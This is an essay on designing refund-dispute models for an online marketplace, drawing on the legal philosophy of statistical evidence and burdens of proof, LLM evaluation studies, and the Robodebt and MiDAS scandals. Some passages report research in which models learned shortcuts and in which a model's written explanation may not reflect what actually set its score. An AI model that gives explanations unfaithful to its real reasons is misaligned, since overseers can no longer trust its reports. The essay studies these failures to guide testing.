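In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) make a similar distinction between two programs used in American criminal cases. COMPAS uses a criminal record and an interview to estimate how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Its estimate contributed to Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. When he objected that the estimate was not about him individually, the court accepted that COMPAS compares people with "a similar data group", but replied that the judge had other information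 too. The other program, TrueAllele, calculates how likely it is that a particular person left a DNA trace at a crime scene. Schmidt and colleagues regard the COMPAS score as bare statistical evidence, but argue that the DNA result, although also a probability, can sometimes count as evidence about the individual.

Part of the difference is that COMPAS predicts something that hasn't happened yet and so can't have left a trace. A parcel dispute is about a past event, which will often have left a scan, a photograph or a message from the driver. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls traces of an event "diagnostic evidence" and profile traits "predictive evidence", and notes that actual cases often combine the two. A refund model will usually combine them too, so the designer needs to know how much each contributes to the score.

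### Accuracy over many cases

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, doubts that this difference should count for much against accuracy. What Chiao calls the "Anodyne Thought" is that we always have a reason to want accurate verdicts, even if other values sometimes outweigh it. The "Powerful Intuition" is that showing something to be true of many people like you is very different from showing that it is true of you. He examines several ways of using the second to defeat the first and finds none convincing. A judge who refuses bail because of a defendant's demeanour, drug use and unemployment is also generalising from other people, often without having tested the generalisation.

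Chiao argues mainly against the sensitivity requirement, which concerns what the court would have believed in a single case if the claim had been false. He proposes judging a method by how well it separates true claims from false ones over many cases. One measure is the share of guilty people it catches, which statisticians also call sensitivity, in a different sense. Another is specificity, the share of innocent people it clears.

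He applies these measures to the rule "convict anyone who was in the yard", first counting only the 100 prisoners and then adding 9,900 innocent people from the surrounding town.

| | Yard only | Yard and town |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 99 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
| Innocent people convicted | 1 | 1 |
| Innocent people cleared | 0 | 9,900 |
| Specificity | 0 of 1, or 0% | 9,900 of 9,901, or 99.99% |
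| Share of convictions that are correct | 99% | 99% |

(Chiao gives the second specificity as 0.99, which is a slip.)

The rule goes from useless to almost perfect at clearing the innocent, even though it convicts the same people. Chiao concludes that the value of the evidence depends on whom we suspected beforehand. If the whole town had been under suspicion, we would learn a great deal from knowing who was in the yard. But he adds that a rule deserves no credit for clearing people nobody suspected.

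A marketplace could make its own system look better than it is in the same way. If the system refunds all 1,000 buyers who complain, its specificity among those buyers is zero. If the marketplace also counts 99,000 buyers who received their parcels and never complained, specificity rises to 99.6%, but the system still refunds 390 untrue claims. The marketplace should therefore count only disputed claims. At a threshold of 0.5, the model from the parcel example accepts 540 of the 610 true claims (89%) and rejects 230 of the 390 untrue ones (59%).

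Long-run accuracy is a strong reason to use a model. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a century of evidence, beginning with parole studies in the 1920s, that statistical methods outperform expert judgement on problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Refund claims are often of this kind. But a model based on postcodes could have the same accuracy figures as one based on courier scans, so those figures can't show which one the marketplace has. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes a related complaint that using accuracy to justify COMPAS denied Loomis serious consideration of whether an aggregate measure suited his situation.

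The difference still affects incentives, because sellers gain nothing by paying for proof of delivery if postcodes decide refunds. The postcode model's mistakes also harm the same neighbourhoods every time. So if the two models are about equally accurate, the marketplace should choose the one based on scans.

### When the evidence is in the pattern

Demanding proof about the individual can also deny people justice. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia argued that the state's process was racially biased. His statistics indicated that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of black victims. As Chiao recounts, the US Supreme Court held that even if the analysis was sound, it did not show that any official had discriminated against McCleskey himself.

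In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), lawyers tried to bring a single case against Wal-Mart for 1.5 million women who worked there. They had evidence of significant disparities in how many women reached management. Wal-Mart left pay and promotion decisions to local managers. A majority of the court refused to let the case proceed as a class action, partly because the figures did not show that any particular woman had suffered discrimination. The court split five to four on this point, as it had in McCleskey's case.

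These statistics differ from the ownership figures in the Blue Bus case. If Georgia's process had been fair, the pattern of sentences would probably have been different, so the statistics are evidence of how the process worked. They are much weaker evidence that McCleskey would have avoided a death sentence under a fair process. A court could reasonably have distinguished between the two claims and required Georgia to correct the process or review the sentences without first determining which ones bias had changed.

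A buyer who suspects that a refund model is biased against her neighbourhood can't prove this from her own refusal, because some honest buyers are refused in every neighbourhood. She needs figures for many buyers, which only the marketplace has. A marketplace that requires evidence about the particular parcel in a refund dispute should still accept aggregate evidence when someone complains about the system itself.

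### Change the facts and keep the group

The debate suggests a practical test, although applying it to refunds is an inference, not an established standard. A tester takes a real claim, changes the evidence about what happened to the parcel, keeps the buyer's group traits the same, and checks whether the score moves. The tester then changes the traits, keeps the evidence the same, and checks the score again.

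Suppose a buyer claims that a parcel never arrived. The buyer lives in a postcode where most past claims were true, and the courier has no delivery scan for the parcel. One model uses only the postcode and the other uses only the courier's record. Both give a 0.9 probability that the claim is true.

| Version of the claim | Postcode model | Scan model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delivery scan added, same postcode | 0.9 | 0.2 |
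| No delivery scan, postcode where few claims were true | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Courier's record unavailable, same postcode | 0.9 | 0.61 |

The postcode model fails because its score is the same whether or not the courier recorded a delivery. The scan model passes, but when the record is unavailable, it falls back to 0.61, the share of all 1,000 claims that are true. This is a sensible probability, but it is only a base rate, and the marketplace should treat it as one.

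Most real models will fall between these two. Suppose adding a delivery scan lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7. At a threshold of 0.75, the scan changes the verdict, but at 0.5 the buyer wins either way. The designer should record both how far the score moved and whether the verdict changed.

Past cases can show how far the score should move. Suppose the courier records a delivery scan for 85% of the parcels that arrived and, by mistake, for 14% of those that didn't. Among the 1,000 claims, about 332 untrue ones and 85 true ones would have a delivery scan, so the probability that a claim is true is about 0.2 with a scan and 0.9 without one. A model whose score drops only to 0.7 gives the scan too little weight, unless other evidence in the file explains the difference.

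Legal researchers already run tests of this kind on language models. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes changing one fact at a time in real judgments and submitting each version as a separate query, so that the model can't compare them. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues divide their edits into those that should change the legal result, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one, and those that shouldn't, such as changing the defendant's gender. A marketplace needs both kinds of edit, because a model could pass the first half of the test by changing its score every time, or the second half by never changing it.

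A postcode can affect the score for a good reason. If drivers in one district often scan parcels before delivering them, a scan there is weaker evidence of delivery, and a good model will take that into account. This is different from treating residents as more or less honest because of where they live. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, writing about law enforcement, argues that treating people as individuals allows statistical prediction only from variables they can anticipate and avoid by their own choices, and a buyer can't easily avoid having a postcode.

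*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) adds a further check for punitive decisions. The evidence must still be informative in a similar world without the background injustice. In the paper's example, a policing algorithm based on historical crime data fails this check, unlike a camera that records offences as they happen. A postcode also fails if it predicts false claims only because past discrimination left its residents poor, so the marketplace shouldn't use it to ban anyone for fraud.

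### What a pass does and does not show

Passing the test shows that the score responds to the recorded evidence in the kinds of cases tested, but not that the record is accurate. Editing a scan doesn't reveal where the parcel is, so the test can't detect a driver who scans parcels and then steals them. The marketplace has to check the scans against deliveries whose outcome it knows, and separately check whether the model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

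A failure on one claim isn't conclusive either. If the buyer has admitted in a message that the parcel arrived, removing the delivery scan should barely change the score. An edit can also leave a file contradictory, for instance with a delivery scan next to the courier's apology for losing the parcel. The designer should test many claims and read the edited files.

A high pass rate can be misleading if the model has trained on similar tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that differ in one decisive fact, so that the facts support the charge in only one case of each pair. After training on such pairs, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, gave the right answer in almost 99% of new cases of the same kind. The researchers then took cases from two other collections and either removed the decisive evidence or left only the accusation. The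 trained model still found the charge established in 94% of these cases from one collection and 97% from the other, up from 85% and 63% before training.

Training had made the model much better at the pairs but worse at noticing that evidence was missing. Wang and colleagues suspect it had learned shortcuts from the way they built the pairs. Their own method, which edits the model while trying to preserve its correct verdicts, still accepted nearly half of the unsupported charges. Larger models may do better, but a marketplace should keep its test cases out of training, write some of them differently, and include claims with no supporting evidence.

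Chen and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. It scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing which statutes it applied when the facts called for a change. Any change counts towards this score, even from one wrong answer to another, so they score correctness separately. A refund test should likewise check the direction of the change, since a delivery scan that raised the probability of a missing parcel would clearly indicate a fault. When Chen and colleagues added misleading material that should have made no difference, the model kept its answer only about 6% of the time.

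### Why a written explanation does not settle it

Asking a language model why it gave a claim 0.9 is easier than testing it with an altered file, but the answer is more text generated from the same file and may not identify what determined the score. The model might cite the courier's lack of a delivery record, which is a good reason for a high score, even if the postcode determined the score. Suppose the tester adds a delivery scan, the score stays at 0.9, and the model now writes that couriers sometimes scan parcels by mistake. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but together with the unchanged score they suggest that the scan had little effect on the score.

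Asking the model to reason before it answers doesn't remove the problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that asked for reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score for changing its answer only from 0.74 to 0.75, and the share of answers that survived misleading material fell from about 6% to 4%. These figures measure the answers, not whether the reasoning faithfully explained them, but they give little reason to rely on reasoning instead of a test. Explanations are still useful for choosing what to test. If a model's explanation mentions the missing scan, testers can start by changing that fact.

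*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that the people affected by a decision should be able to run such tests themselves. A lawyer can't cross-examine an algorithm like a human decision-maker, but if it gives a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, the lawyer can change an input and see exactly how much the score moves. The company wouldn't have to disclose how its model works. But unlimited testing would let dishonest buyers search for the wording that scores best. *Beyond Explanation* proposes that licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk areas. A marketplace could use the same arrangement to let a buyer find out whether she was refused a refund because of the scan or her postcode.

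## Ask whether the evidence is complete enough to decide

Two refund claims can have the same probability of 0.7 even though the marketplace knows far more about one than the other. Suppose one file holds the tracking history, a photograph of the doorstep, the courier's location record and messages from both sides, with some of this evidence favouring the buyer and some the seller. The other holds only a tracking status of "delayed".

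If the model is calibrated for both thin and full files, and the marketplace has to rule today, it should treat the two claims alike, because about 30% of each kind are untrue. But the marketplace may be able to wait and find out more. It has little left to learn about the claim with the full file, but one request to the courier could raise the probability that the thin-file claim is true to 0.95 or lower it to 0.34, under the assumptions set out below.

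### Weight of evidence

The thin file lacks what the economist John Maynard Keynes called "weight". The book chapter *Weight of Evidence* describes weight as how fully developed the evidence is, as distinct from how far it favours one side. A delivery scan would lower the probability that the parcel is missing but add to the weight of the evidence.

Cohen, whose conjunction paradox came up earlier, thought probability could not capture this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with a rumour that a defendant spent the night of a crime at a bar. The rumour is poor evidence that he was there. But if it leaves that claim with a low probability, the probability that he was somewhere else must be high, as if the rumour were good evidence for that. The usual reply is to measure the evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is barely above one for a rumour, so the rumour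 barely changes either probability. That resolves the rumour example, but at a threshold of 0.5 the marketplace would still refund a buyer on the base rate alone, with no evidence about the parcel.

In *Evidential Completeness and the Burden of Proof*, Nance (1998) examines evidence that the parties should present but don't. He measures completeness against what a conscientious investigation would be expected to produce. In his later book, *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), he rejects the assumption that weight is just one factor in an overall judgment of how well the evidence supports a claim. In his account, the court makes sure that the evidence is reasonably complete, and the judge or jury then decides whether it meets the standard of proof.

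This division suits software well. The marketplace can list the records each kind of dispute should have, and check the file against that list before comparing the score with the threshold. The list should be longer when more is at stake. For a £60 parcel, a conscientious investigator might check the courier's location record but not hire a private detective. *Weight of Evidence* likewise connects weight to policy choices about how much accuracy matters.

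### When a gap should change the probability

David Kaye kept the probability threshold as the only test, but argued in 1979 that a court should lower the probability when a claimant offers only a statistic, because such thin evidence is suspicious.

Probability theory supports him when the claimant could have provided better evidence. Suppose a buyer whose claim has a 0.7 probability of being true mentions a doorbell camera, but doesn't send the footage when the marketplace asks for it. If 80% of buyers with true claims would send it, but only 30% of those with untrue claims, her failure to send it has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. That lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.4.

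But if the footage is missing because the camera's maker deletes everything after a week, its absence is equally likely whichever side is right, and the probability should stay at 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for Kaye. Mrs. Brown might have found more evidence about the bus that hit her, but nobody is to blame for the thin evidence in Gatecrasher and Prisoners. Adjusting the probability for missing evidence could also count the gap twice, since the probability from a model trained on many incomplete files may already reflect it.

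Lazic proposes a more general discount, which raises the likelihood ratio to a power c. This power is 1 when the evidence is complete and closer to 0 when much of it is missing. A lower power moves the ratio closer to 1, so incomplete evidence counts for less. In his example, prosecutors can prove motive, threats, the purchase of a weapon and the suspect's presence, but nobody has found a body, so the victim may be alive.

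The formula can make the marketplace refund a buyer because the file is thin. Since 61% of all the parcel claims are true, it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.27 to bring a claim's probability down to 0.3. If the file is thin and the designer sets c at 0.3, the ratio becomes 0.68 and the probability rises to 0.51, so the marketplace pays. Discounting makes sense when the original likelihood ratios were overconfident. If the 0.3 was already calibrated, the discount makes it wrong, and in either case the marketplace still doesn't have the missing record.

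### How far the estimate could still move

An estimate is resilient if new evidence is unlikely to move it far. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) describes a theory by Marcello Di Bello that requires resilience for conviction, in addition to a high probability of guilt. The evidence must be as complete as a reasonable fact-finder would expect, and the case must withstand the further evidence and arguments that could reasonably emerge. The prisoners' 0.99 probability of guilt looks fragile by this measure, because a single eyewitness who cleared one of them would sharply lower the probability that he is guilty.

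One objection is that someone can always imagine more evidence, so no estimate would ever be resilient enough. A second objection, which succeeds, is that resilience can't explain what is wrong with convicting the prisoners. In Prisoners there is no more evidence to find, and learning this would not make the 99% a better reason to convict.

Imaginary evidence is easier to deal with, because a marketplace only has to consider inquiries it could make. *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence* treats the matter as a stopping problem, in which a decision-maker has to estimate her own "relevant ignorance" to judge how complete her information is. She can do this for one specific inquiry, even if it sounds impossible in general, by listing the possible answers, estimating how likely each is and working out what she would do after hearing it.

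### What one more record is worth

Suppose a wrong refund and a wrong refusal each cost £60, so the threshold for a refund is 0.5, and a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true. For £5, the marketplace can get the courier's location record, which shows whether the driver stopped at the buyer's address. Assume the driver stopped there in 90% of untrue claims and 20% of true ones.

Of 100 such claims, 60 are true and 40 untrue. The record will show a stop for 12 of the true claims and 36 of the untrue ones, which lowers the probability for those 48 claims to 0.25. It will show no stop for 48 true claims and 4 untrue ones, which raises the probability for those 52 to 0.92.

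Without the record, the marketplace refunds all 100 buyers and makes 40 mistakes. With it, the marketplace refuses 48 and refunds 52, and makes 16 mistakes (12 wrong refusals and 4 wrong refunds). Avoiding 24 mistakes at £60 each saves £1,440, so the record is worth £14.40 per claim, or £9.40 after the £5 fee. If the courier charged for every request but answered only a third of them, for reasons unrelated to the parcel, each request would be worth £4.80, which is less than the fee, and the marketplace should not ask.

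All of the value comes from the 48 claims where the record changes the verdict. The table repeats the calculation for each band of the parcel example, assuming the record is equally informative in every band.

| Score | If the driver stopped there | If the driver did not | Value of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.99 | £0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.92 | £14.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.77 | £10.20 |
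| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.47 | £0 |

A better estimate improves a verdict only if it could fall on the other side of the threshold. For a claim at 0.9, the buyer would still get the refund even if the record lowered the probability by 23 points. Requesting the record for the 500 claims in the two middle bands costs £2,500, cuts total errors from 230 to 124 and saves £6,360. Requesting it for the other 500 costs another £2,500 and doesn't change any verdicts.

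The threshold therefore affects which claims are worth an inquiry. If a wrong refund cost £180 and a wrong refusal £60, the threshold would be 0.75. A record showing a stop at the address would then change the verdict on a claim at 0.9 from refund to refusal. Checking the record for that claim would be worth £5.40, slightly more than it costs.

Considering records one at a time can also mislead. If a claim has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, neither the location record nor an equally informative photograph could change the verdict alone, but if both indicated delivery, the probability would fall to 0.31. A designer should check combinations of records before concluding that further inquiry is pointless.

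For a cheap parcel, where a mistake costs £8 instead of £60, the record is worth only £1.92 for a claim at 0.6, so the marketplace would never buy it. That is reasonable for each claim on its own, but dishonest buyers may notice that nobody investigates small claims. Checking a random sample of small claims would discourage those buyers, and the marketplace can still collect almost-free records for every claim.

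### Language models that choose what to check

An AI agent faces the same choice whenever it can run a search or a test before acting. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) starts with a game in which a prize is hidden in one of three boxes. The agent can name a box immediately or check one first, but every check shrinks the prize. If each check leaves 80% of the prize, the agent should name a box only when it is more than 80% sure, and otherwise check the most likely one.

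The small model Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games when the prompt left out the probabilities and in 94% when it included them. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the probabilities didn't help, and the model followed the best strategy in only 20% of games.

The gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks. When the model had to decide whether to accept a penalty for searching before it answered a factual question, giving it estimated probabilities raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a coding task, the estimates raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without further training, and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it. The coding agent trained without the estimates always ran a test before its first attempt, however large the penalty for testing. The box game shows that a small model can weigh penalties against probabilities, but the model had exact probabilities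 in that game, and it won't have them in a refund dispute.

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) had a language model estimate the probabilities in a simulated coding task and a program use those estimates to calculate the best action. The program's choices were as good as those it made with the true probabilities, and better than the model's own choices.

Their main example is telephone support, where an agent has to find out why a customer can't send picture messages. A simple rule is to start with the check that has the highest probability of finding a fault per turn of conversation. A check that finds a fault half the time and takes two turns scores 0.25, so it should come after one that finds a fault 75% of the time in a single turn. In practice, running all the checks mattered more than their order. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model, failed mostly because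 it passed customers to a human while it still had checks to try. For the marketplace, this suggests that the model should estimate how informative a record would be and ordinary software should do the arithmetic.

### More data without more weight

A long file can look complete even if nothing in it helps answer the question. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked twelve models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. Across 40 cases, the models answered 6.5% of the time with only the question, 14.8% with two past prices added, and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. The average distance between their stated probabilities and 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

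In a separate experiment on 24 events, the models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number was invented. Visibly irrelevant data did lower the rate, which fell to 3.5% in the share-price cases when the panel was about a different company.

The jump to 54% is less reckless than it sounds, because Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment, even a probability of 52%. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the figure for the full panel is 7.5%. Still, the answers were slightly worse than always saying 50%. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%.

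The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and some of its findings are weaker than the share-price result. Aggarwal found similar increases for sport and weather, but had no recorded outcomes to confirm that those questions were unpredictable, and the weather panels included a rain forecast with some predictive skill. Nearly all of the invented panels' effect came from three Anthropic models. Four of the other models never answered, and three almost always did.

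One remedy was to tell the models in the prompt to decide first whether the question could be answered at all. This cut the rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%. The result fits Nance's division of the work and suggests that a refund system should check whether the file can settle the dispute before deciding who should win. The system should not measure completeness by counting documents, since twenty tracking updates from the week before delivery may contain nothing about what happened at the door.

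### When the parties' arguments sway the model

A dispute file also contains the buyer's and seller's arguments. A good argument can draw attention to a missing record or a fact the adjudicator has overlooked, but it can also just make the same evidence sound better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the advocate matters. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the judges who heard them. Four language models wrote short arguments for each side, and 20 other set-ups, some using the same models, acted as judges.

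Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to the sides at random, so each advocate should have won half the time if only the merits counted. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won about 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this persuasion is appropriate, because these were hard cases with no agreed answer, and a judge whom no argument can persuade isn't giving the parties a hearing. Advocates did slightly better in all eight comparisons when they had seen the arguments from the real case, which is some evidence that substance mattered. But two law graduates who compared the arguments did not rate the weakest advocate as low as the models did, and they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges or measure whether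 the arguments improved the decisions, so these results don't show whether the models are too easily persuaded.

The effect of order is harder to defend. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% for the large commercial models. The worst result came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which had also seemed the hardest to persuade. Better advocates apparently had little effect on it because it could barely distinguish good arguments from bad. When given only one side's arguments, it changed its original answer in 82% of trials.

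Most parcel disputes depend on facts rather than difficult points of law, so the effects may be smaller there. A marketplace can easily check by scoring each claim twice, once with the buyer's argument first and once with the seller's. If the verdict changes, the score is too unstable to decide the claim, however complete the records are. The marketplace can also score the records alone before adding the arguments. If a seller's message then lowers a claim from 0.7 to 0.4, the model should be able to identify a fact in the message that explains the drop, and the marketplace can check that fact with the courier.

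## Choose the default and who must prove what

Some claims stay doubtful even after a marketplace has collected every record worth paying for. Suppose a buyer says a parcel never came, the seller says it did, and the courier's records fit both accounts. The marketplace still has to decide whether the buyer or the seller gets the money.

A Roman judge could avoid deciding a case by swearing that it was not clear to him. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a modern judge cannot. The modern rule makes sense because a court that refused to rule would let whoever held the money keep it, which would amount to a judgment that nobody had to justify. Linna and Linna add that the rules for settling cases with insufficient evidence are often complex and unwritten. An AI system that decided such a case without applying them would bypass a basic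 part of procedural justice.

### How the law settles doubt

The main rule is the burden of proof. A claimant who fails to meet it loses, even if the court doesn't find the claimant's story false.

A burden of production applies earlier than the burden of persuasion and requires a party to bring some evidence before the other side has to answer. Betty Smith's claim against the bus company Rapid Transit failed at this stage, so the company never had to persuade a jury that the bus belonged to someone else. A marketplace can assign the two burdens to different people. It can require the seller to hand over the courier's record, and rule for the buyer if the seller ignores the request. If the seller provides the record, the marketplace can still require the buyer to prove the claim.

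A presumption requires a court to treat one fact as established once someone has proved another, unless the other side rebuts it. For example, courts commonly presume that a properly addressed and stamped letter reached its destination. Some presumptions shift only the burden of production, so they stop applying when the other side offers evidence, and the court weighs all the evidence as usual. Others shift the burden of proof, so the other side loses unless it proves the opposite.

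A marketplace might presume that a parcel arrived if the courier scanned it as delivered. With the scan figures used earlier, the presumption would be right about 80% of the time, so it is a reasonable starting point. But if buyers had no practical way to rebut it, the marketplace would refuse all of the roughly 85 true claims in which the scan was mistaken. If a model's score already reflects the scan, adding the presumption would count the scan twice.

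The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that the law behind a claim determines which facts matter to it. The law often divides the burden too, so that the claimant proves the claim and the defendant proves any defence. A claimant can then win even when the claim as a whole will probably not hold up. Suppose the standard is 0.75, the buyer must prove that the parcel is missing, and the seller must prove that the buyer asked the courier to leave it outside. The probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the two facts are independent. The buyer meets the standard, the seller doesn't, and the marketplace pays. Yet the probability that the buyer deserves a refund is only 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. A marketplace that divides the burden should also check the probability of the whole claim.

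### The same standard with the burden reversed

Under a standard of 0.75, the cut-off for a refund is 0.75 if buyers must prove non-delivery and 0.25 if sellers must prove delivery. The single claim at 0.7 is therefore refused under the first rule and refunded under the second. The table shows the effect of this choice on all 1,000 parcel claims.

| Who bears the burden | Refunds | Untrue claims refunded | True claims refused | Total errors |
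|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 400 | 40 | 250 | 290 |
| Sellers | 900 | 300 | 10 | 310 |

The reversal changes the verdict on the 500 claims that score 0.6 or 0.3. All 500 buyers now get refunds, including 240 whose claims are true and 260 whose parcels arrived. At £60 a parcel, sellers pay out £54,000 instead of £24,000. Errors rise only from 290 to 310, but buyers suffer 250 of the errors under the first rule, while sellers suffer 300 under the second.

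At a standard of 0.5, these verdicts are the same whether the buyer or the seller has the burden of proof. At 0.95, neither side could meet the standard in any of these claims, so the marketplace would refund nobody if buyers had the burden and everybody if sellers did. People therefore learn very little from a promise to "require strong proof" until the marketplace says who has to supply it.

If buyers must prove non-delivery to a threshold of 0.75, a wrong refund counts as three times as bad as a wrong refusal. Making sellers prove delivery to the same threshold reverses that ratio. A marketplace that calculated 0.75 from its estimate of how bad each error is would contradict that estimate if it then shifted the burden to sellers without changing the threshold.

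Moving the burden of proof, like moving the threshold, can change what people do. Sellers who have to prove delivery have a reason to pay for tracking and photographs, and better records would leave fewer claims in the middle probability bands.

### Reasons for placing the burden

Usually, anyone who wants to change the existing state of affairs must justify the change. This protects people from having to defend what they have against every accusation. But a marketplace can decide what the existing state is. A buyer with a missing parcel has to ask for money back if the marketplace pays sellers immediately, but the seller has to ask for payment if the marketplace holds the money until delivery. The dispute is the same either way, so the existing state is a weaker reason for making one side prove its case when the adjudicator also designed the payment system.

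Access to evidence is often a reason for the opposite answer. A buyer whose parcel never came has little proof of that, while the seller chose the courier and can ask for its records. Placing the burden of proof on the seller gives the person with better access to the evidence a reason to produce it.

It also matters which mistake the marketplace can undo. If it wrongly refuses a refund, it can still pay when the courier later finds the parcel in a depot. Recovering money from a dishonest buyer who has closed her account is harder, which is a reason to refuse in doubtful cases. But if the seller is a large retailer, it can usually bear the loss more easily than the buyer can, which is a reason to pay.

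In an ordinary parcel dispute, these reasons conflict. The buyer wants the change and a wrong refund is harder to undo, but the seller can get the evidence and may find the loss easier to absorb. No formula ranks these reasons, but separate rules can handle them. Reversibility and the ability to bear a loss affect how much harm an error does, so they belong in the threshold. A marketplace that also used them to place the burden would count them twice. A burden of production better handles unequal access to evidence, because a seller who could have supplied the courier's record and didn't will lose. The existing state of affairs then only has to break ties, which are rare at a threshold of 0.5.

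The reasons conflict much less when a government demands money back from someone on benefits. The government wants the change, can compel employers to produce records, can collect a real debt later and can absorb the loss if it never collects. Australia and Michigan nevertheless built systems that left the individual to disprove the claim.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people reported with the income records employers sent to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain. From 2016, an online system did much of this work. When someone did not reply or gave an incomplete answer, the system spread the income evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the averages.

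Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. If the tax record lists her as employed all year, averaging her annual income assigns $500 to each of the 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden $6,500 of income while on benefits, although she reported every dollar correctly. The annual total is right, but it is not evidence of when she earned the money.

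Something similar happened to Ms H, a complainant in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman. She had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there for the full financial year, and the department billed her $5,874.53. She couldn't get payslips because the business had changed hands several times, and staff told her that she was responsible for contacting the employer. The department had already confirmed with the employer in December 2010 that she had left. It eventually reduced her debt to zero.

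People had 21 days to respond at first and 28 later, and they could get extensions if they asked. Some had to find records from 2010–11, although the department's website had said they needed to keep employment records for only six months. The department had the power to demand the records from employers but stopped using it. This helped it plan about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* concludes that the scheme "effectively reversed the onus of proof".

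Glenn considered the debts accurate on the information the department had. About 20% of cases ended without a debt, and he rejected calling this an error rate because these people had simply explained the discrepancy when asked. But that figure can't show whether the debts of people who never replied were correct, and the department had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reprints, it also condemned the "sheer unreasonableness" of asking recipients to establish what they had earned up to five years earlier.

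The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, and in 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based even partly on averaging. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people in June 2026. The scheme had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, and some victims died by suicide. It has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

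### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and inferred dishonesty from silence. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for conflicts between benefit claims and the wages that employers reported. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, when MiDAS found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If the claimant didn't answer, the default was a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

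The agency then demanded repayment of the overpaid benefits, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Fraud in these cases required both an overpayment and intentional deception. A conflict in the wage records is some evidence of overpayment, but MiDAS had no way to assess deception, so it presumed it by default. Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account almost a year after her benefits had ended. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but people who no longer claim benefits have an innocent reason to ignore such messages.

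Failing to answer the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 30% of people with a wage conflict had committed fraud, and 60% of those who committed fraud didn't answer, compared with 40% of the others. A missing answer would raise the probability of fraud from 30% to only 39%.

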